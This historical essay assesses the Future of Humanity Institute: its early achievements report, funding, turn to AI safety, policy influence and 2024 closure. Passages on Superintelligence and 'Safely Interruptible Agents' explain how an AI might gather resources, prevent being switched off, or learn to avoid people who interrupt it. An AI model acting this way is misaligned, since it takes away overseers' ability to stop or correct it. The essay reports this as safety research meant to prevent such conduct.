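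The reply fits the earliest years well, when the EU-funded ENHANCE project was one of FHI's main concerns. Applying for funding also took time. A commenter on *Room for more funding at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a later LessWrong post, complained of how much "time and energy even small grant applications can suck from you".

It fits the years of the Achievements Report less well. The EU project ended in 2008, and the School and private donors each supplied about half of the next year's budget, so academic grants can't have paid for much of FHI's work that year. Journals are slow, though, so research for the EU project may still have been coming out, and some of the donations may have come with conditions.

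Grants also don't explain why FHI hired the two researchers Althaus named. Roache and Mandelbaum were both James Martin Research Fellows, so the School presumably paid for their posts, not an outside grant for a particular project. FHI hired Roache to work on enhancement and chose Mandelbaum from many applicants. Bostrom didn't need a funder to prompt him to write "Why I want to be a posthuman when I grow up" (2008), since enhancement was one of the three subjects he had chosen for FHI at the start.

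Bostrom gave a better explanation for the hires in the same discussion. FHI's research topics depended on whom it could recruit, and it sometimes had to choose between a weaker candidate who already worked in the field and a stronger one who might move on to something irrelevant. Shulman roughly estimated that a researcher cost $200,000 for two years and that FHI got one as useful as Sandberg or Toby Ord for every two or three it hired. On those figures, two years of such a person cost $400,000 to $600,000, and a third to a half of the new hires would be what donors like Althaus wanted, which is a decent return but hardly "a high fraction".

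The timing also suggests that money only partly determined how much FHI worked on AI. FHI held a conference on machine intelligence in January 2011, probably a few months after it wrote the Achievements Report. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, its staff began to spend more time on AI in the early 2010s because the technology was advancing again. Large donations for AI safety came only later. More unrestricted money in 2009 would probably have led to some more work on AI, but FHI would also have had to find people who wanted to do it. Shulman suggested that donors who cared mainly about AI could get round this by funding a post reserved for machine intelligence, and then judging FHI by what that person produced.

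## How does the report compare with what the institute later became?

The work that made FHI famous had already begun when it wrote the Achievements Report. According to Sandberg, Bostrom started a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI soon grew too large. That chapter became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller. The report's totals of books, articles and chapters couldn't include a draft, so they leave out what was probably the most important work anyone at FHI was doing.

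### The turn to AI

In January 2011 FHI held the Winter Intelligence Conference, its first on AI. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the new AI company DeepMind, gave a talk, and an early manuscript of Bostrom's book circulated among the audience. FHI then hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey to work on technical AI safety, and in 2016 it opened a research centre on AI strategy.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked how people could control a machine far more capable than themselves. Much of his argument rests on two ideas. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that a machine's capability and its goals are independent, so a brilliant machine need not have good goals. The second, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that machines with very different goals would have reason to do some of the same things, such as gathering resources and preventing anyone from switching them off. An AI with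 a badly chosen goal could therefore be dangerous without malice. In Bostrom's best-known example, an AI told to improve a paperclip factory turns the whole Earth into paperclip factories.

Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology who joined FHI in 2011, disagreed with part of this. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that most uses of AI don't need a machine with goals of its own. Companies could get many of the same benefits from a large collection of AI services, each with a limited task. His argument depends on what companies will want to build, so it becomes less reassuring if customers want AI that acts on its own.

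By 2016 researchers from FHI and DeepMind were meeting every week, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016*. That year Armstrong and DeepMind's Laurent Orseau presented *Safely Interruptible Agents*. If people stop a cleaning robot whenever it gets too near a staircase, and the robot learns from rewards, it may learn that being stopped reduces its reward and start avoiding the people who stop it. Orseau and Armstrong looked for learning methods that interruptions would not distort, and showed that Q-learning, a common method, is already one of them. A Q-learning agent updates its estimates as if it will take the best available action next, whatever it really does, so forcing it to do something else doesn't bias those estimates.

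The new work had much the same aim as Armstrong's "Utility indifference", which imagined an AI with explosives attached, but it dealt with learning methods that engineers were using. It covered only certain agents that learn by trial and error, not the harder case of an AI that already understands what an off switch does.

FHI also came to think that technical solutions would not be enough, because someone has to get developers to use them. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, joined in 2017 to set up a programme on AI governance. It grew into FHI's largest team. In 2021 it left Oxford to escape what Sandberg calls the faculty's bureaucratic restrictions, and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

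### What Oxford claimed for the book

The University of Oxford's *AI*, a case study for the 2021 REF, is the fullest official attempt to show that this work had any effect. Oxford claimed that *Superintelligence* had sold over 250,000 copies, appeared in 31 languages and reached more than seven million people. The last figure seems to come from views of Bostrom's TED talk, with 4.8 million on TED's site and 2.2 million on YouTube. Those views don't measure how many people read the book, and some will be repeat views.

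Oxford also claimed several effects on policy:

- A House of Commons committee recommended a standing commission on AI after hearing from FHI's Owen Cotton-Barratt in 2016.
- A House of Lords committee, after hearing from Bostrom in 2017, recommended more funding for PhDs in AI, and recommended that anyone applying for AI research money should have to show awareness of how others might misuse the work.
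- An all-party parliamentary group quoted Dafoe when it recommended that the UK pay more attention to AI policy abroad.
- OpenAI said it would adopt several recommendations from a 2020 report on making AI developers' claims easier to check.

This is better evidence than Oxford had for 2008 to 2010 because it names particular recommendations, though a recommendation doesn't show that policy changed. FHI wrote in its 2016 review that the government intended to create the commission, but four years later Oxford claimed only the recommendation. Most AI researchers would welcome a recommendation for more AI PhDs, whatever they thought of Bostrom. The OpenAI example is weaker than it looks, because the FHI researchers Oxford credits were "led by Miles Brundage", whose employment at FHI ended in August 2018 according to Oxford's staff list. Oxford mainly cited talks by Bostrom as evidence that FHI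 had influenced the policies of DeepMind, the Bank of England and others.

The strongest claim for FHI's later influence is in philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, had committed about $115 million to reducing risks from advanced AI since 2015. Its chief executive publicly said that FHI's *Superintelligence* had helped persuade him that the problem was important. The book thus helped change where a lot of money went, though most of it went to other organisations. Nothing known from the Achievements Report had a comparable effect. It is unknown how much of the $115 million Open Philanthropy would have spent anyway.

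### Money and staff

In its first decade FHI lived mainly on the School. Sandberg puts the School's original grant and extensions at £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, or about £200,000 a year, which fits David Althaus's estimate of the budget reasonably well. The larger grants came after the book:

| Year | Funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit | $1.8m |
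| 2015 | European Research Council | €2m |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £1.6m |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | up to £13.3m |

The 2018 donation was the largest in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018). It was about three times what the School, private donors and the insurer Amlin had together given FHI up to 2016. FHI grew from the handful of researchers in the Achievements Report to about 24 people by the end of 2016, counting associates and support staff, and around 40 just before the pandemic.

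FHI was partly right in 2010 to blame its limits on thin staffing. By 2018 it had a governance team, a biosecurity team and a two-year training programme for young researchers, which two researchers could not have run. But FHI produced its greatest success, *Superintelligence*, before it received most of its money. In Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017), the grant's investigator called the book FHI's most significant output so far. The funder also worried that much of FHI's most valuable work came from Bostrom, whose own research already had funding, and that junior researchers got little guidance. Extra money might therefore achieve much less per pound than the money FHI already had.

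FHI's hiring also had mixed results. It offered short contracts, and Sandberg thinks it offered extensions to perhaps 30% of the people it hired. That is close to Carl Shulman's earlier guess about the share of hires who would work out.

After 2020 FHI was short of staff again, but this time it had money and lacked permission to hire. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* reports that $12.25 million of the 2018 award was committed, roughly 70% of the maximum, with the rest conditional on successful hiring. Sandberg says that much of the grant went unspent because the faculty had little capacity to process new hires and then stopped allowing them.

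### What grew and what faded

FHI reviewed itself again for 2016, which allows a rough comparison with the Achievements Report:

| | 2008–2010 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Period | about two years | one year |
| Publications | 3 books, 22 highlighted articles, 34 chapters | no totals |
| Talks | 95 | "dozens" of events |
| Media | about 100 appearances | about 2,500 mentions |
| Policy advice | 23 groups or events | no total, but over a dozen bodies named |
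| Place of AI | hardly appears | two of four research areas |

**Human enhancement** was the first research area to fade. It was not among the institute's four research areas in 2016, which were AI safety, AI strategy, biotechnology safety and "macrostrategy" (how present actions affect humanity's long-run future). Sandberg says this was because AI and existential risk seemed more urgent and the academic debate on enhancement had settled into fixed positions. He and colleagues at the Uehiro Centre continued some of the enhancement work, on drugs that might strengthen or weaken romantic love.

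**Research on risk** grew, and some of it followed directly from *Probing the Improbable*. Insurers rely on the same few catastrophe models, so if one of those models is wrong, many companies will make the same mistake and a single disaster could ruin them all. FHI studied this problem with Amlin, produced a way of scoring the danger in 2015, and then handed the work to another Oxford institute. Sandberg says the work was useful but not a natural fit for FHI. FHI also began to study particular dangers, above all engineered pandemics, for which it hired a former UN official who had worked on the Biological Weapons Convention.

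**Policy advice** grew too, though the office of Singapore's prime minister and the American intelligence research agency IARPA appear as clients in both reviews. By 2021 Boris Johnson was quoting Ord's book *The Precipice* in a speech at the UN, though this didn't commit his government to any policy.

**Press coverage** rose the most, but its figures are the least comparable. In 2010 FHI counted appearances, which took someone's time, while in 2016 it counted every mention on Google News, including one in an interview with Barack Obama. In 2024 Sandberg wrote that FHI had often worried about getting too much coverage, because it used up time and spread misunderstandings. He cites a tabloid story about hibernating robot aliens.

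### The closure

The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024. According to a statement on its website, it had faced "increasing administrative headwinds" within the Faculty of Philosophy, which froze its fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts.

Sandberg calls this a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". An FHI administrator once needed 308 emails to get a small grant into the institute's account, after both the funder and the university had approved it. Ough describes a more serious case, in which a project that forecast the spread of COVID-19 was offered money to expand worldwide. Accepting the money through Oxford proved too difficult, partly because the plan was to pay outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

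Some former staff put part of the blame on FHI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior staff member, wrote that "FHI constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Ough lists some of the faculty's complaints: staff used Gmail instead of the university's email, travelled without risk assessments, and left the faculty paying for a guest's SIM card that nobody had cancelled. Each was minor, but years of them could use up a lot of goodwill. Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021 with a letter saying that Bostrom delegated badly and had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt, and Bostrom thinks it set FHI back by about a year. FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, which staff say Oxford did not take well.

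Ough's evidence comes mostly from FHI's side. The faculty's chair declined to comment, and the university sent him a general statement about reviewing its structures. Still, the Achievements Report fits well with one explanation he reports, from former assistant director Niel Bowerman, who said that the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". In 2010 FHI was still reporting articles and chapters, as a philosophy department would. Unrestricted money later made this less necessary, and probably also gave the faculty less reason to value FHI's work. The Global Priorities Institute, which studied some similar questions in the same faculty but was "more academically legible", outlived FHI and still existed when Ough wrote.

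The email scandal came after the freeze. In 1996 Bostrom, then 23, wrote to a transhumanist mailing list that black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur to describe how others would hear the claim. By his account he apologised within a day. In January 2023, after learning that a critic, Émile Torres, had found the email, he published it himself with a new apology. Some of his own staff thought the apology made things worse. Oxford suspended and investigated him. That August, it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought the apology was sincere.

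The freeze began more than two years before the email resurfaced, so the email can't have caused it. The email could have affected the decision not to renew contracts, which came only months after the investigation ended. Bostrom says the university denied any connection and told him it lacked the capacity to manage FHI, and Oxford has not contradicted him. The faculty had already made its decision in 2023 when the Observer published a critical article about FHI's legacy in April 2024.

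### How FHI judged itself

No comparable review has surfaced for 2011 to 2015, the years in which FHI became known for AI, so accounts of that change rely heavily on what Sandberg and his colleagues remembered a decade later.

By 2016, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had changed its idea of success. In its review, it gave no total for papers and wrote much more about relationships: the weekly meetings with DeepMind, visiting officials, and a 22-day series of talks in California with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the former SIAI. Many of the successes were still inputs, such as growing by a third and raising £1.4 million in pledges, and others were activities. The committee's recommendation went further, because someone outside FHI had acted on what FHI said. FHI admitted no failures in the review, whereas in 2010 it had at least complained about its staffing.

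Sandberg, writing when FHI had no more grants to win, judged it mainly by the ideas and organisations that came out of it. He also admitted three failures:

- FHI did not put enough effort into university politics to keep a stable relationship with its faculty.
- It several times misjudged how other parts of the university would take its messages.
- It kept its informal early structure for too long as it grew.

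These are all failures of management. Sandberg does not say which lines of research turned out to be mistaken or a waste of time, apart from work that FHI did to satisfy funders. There must have been some, given how many speculative subjects the institute took on.

### How others judge it now

Ough admires FHI, but in his 2025 book he claims only that without it the world would have developed AI governance later and with fewer trained people. That seems about right. GovAI grew directly out of FHI, and FHI's former staff work in AI companies, think tanks and governments. It is harder to credit FHI with everything they did after leaving. For example, Jan Leike and Paul Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's judgements of their answers, but Ough dates this work to after their time at FHI.

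Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at FHI, told Ough that a good part of its research was "of low quality and maybe even harmful". She objects to treating AI, pandemics and climate change as separate risks, and would rather study the institutions and incentives that produce all of them. For instance, factory farming makes new diseases more likely, so a researcher who thinks only about protective equipment misses an earlier chance to reduce the risk. FHI's usual reply was that such work is worthwhile but unlikely to produce quick results, especially from a small institute. That is a fair defence of FHI's choice of projects in 2010, but it is less convincing for an institute with forty staff and £13 million on offer.

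Seth Baum, who runs another think tank on catastrophic risk, thinks Bostrom's picture of a single AI taking over the world is outdated, because AI seems to be developing as many systems instead. He doesn't quite call it a mistake, and says the technology may yet turn back towards that scenario. He also credits FHI for backing up its fame with serious research, unlike some better-known commentators on the end of civilisation.

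*Superintelligence* may also have encouraged people to build what it warned about. Sam Altman, who later co-founded OpenAI, called it the best thing he had seen on the risks of AI. Ough suggests that without such a vivid book, executives like Altman might have been less aware of how powerful the technology could become. The book also persuaded a major funder to pay for safety research, so it may have had opposing effects, and sales figures can't show which was larger.
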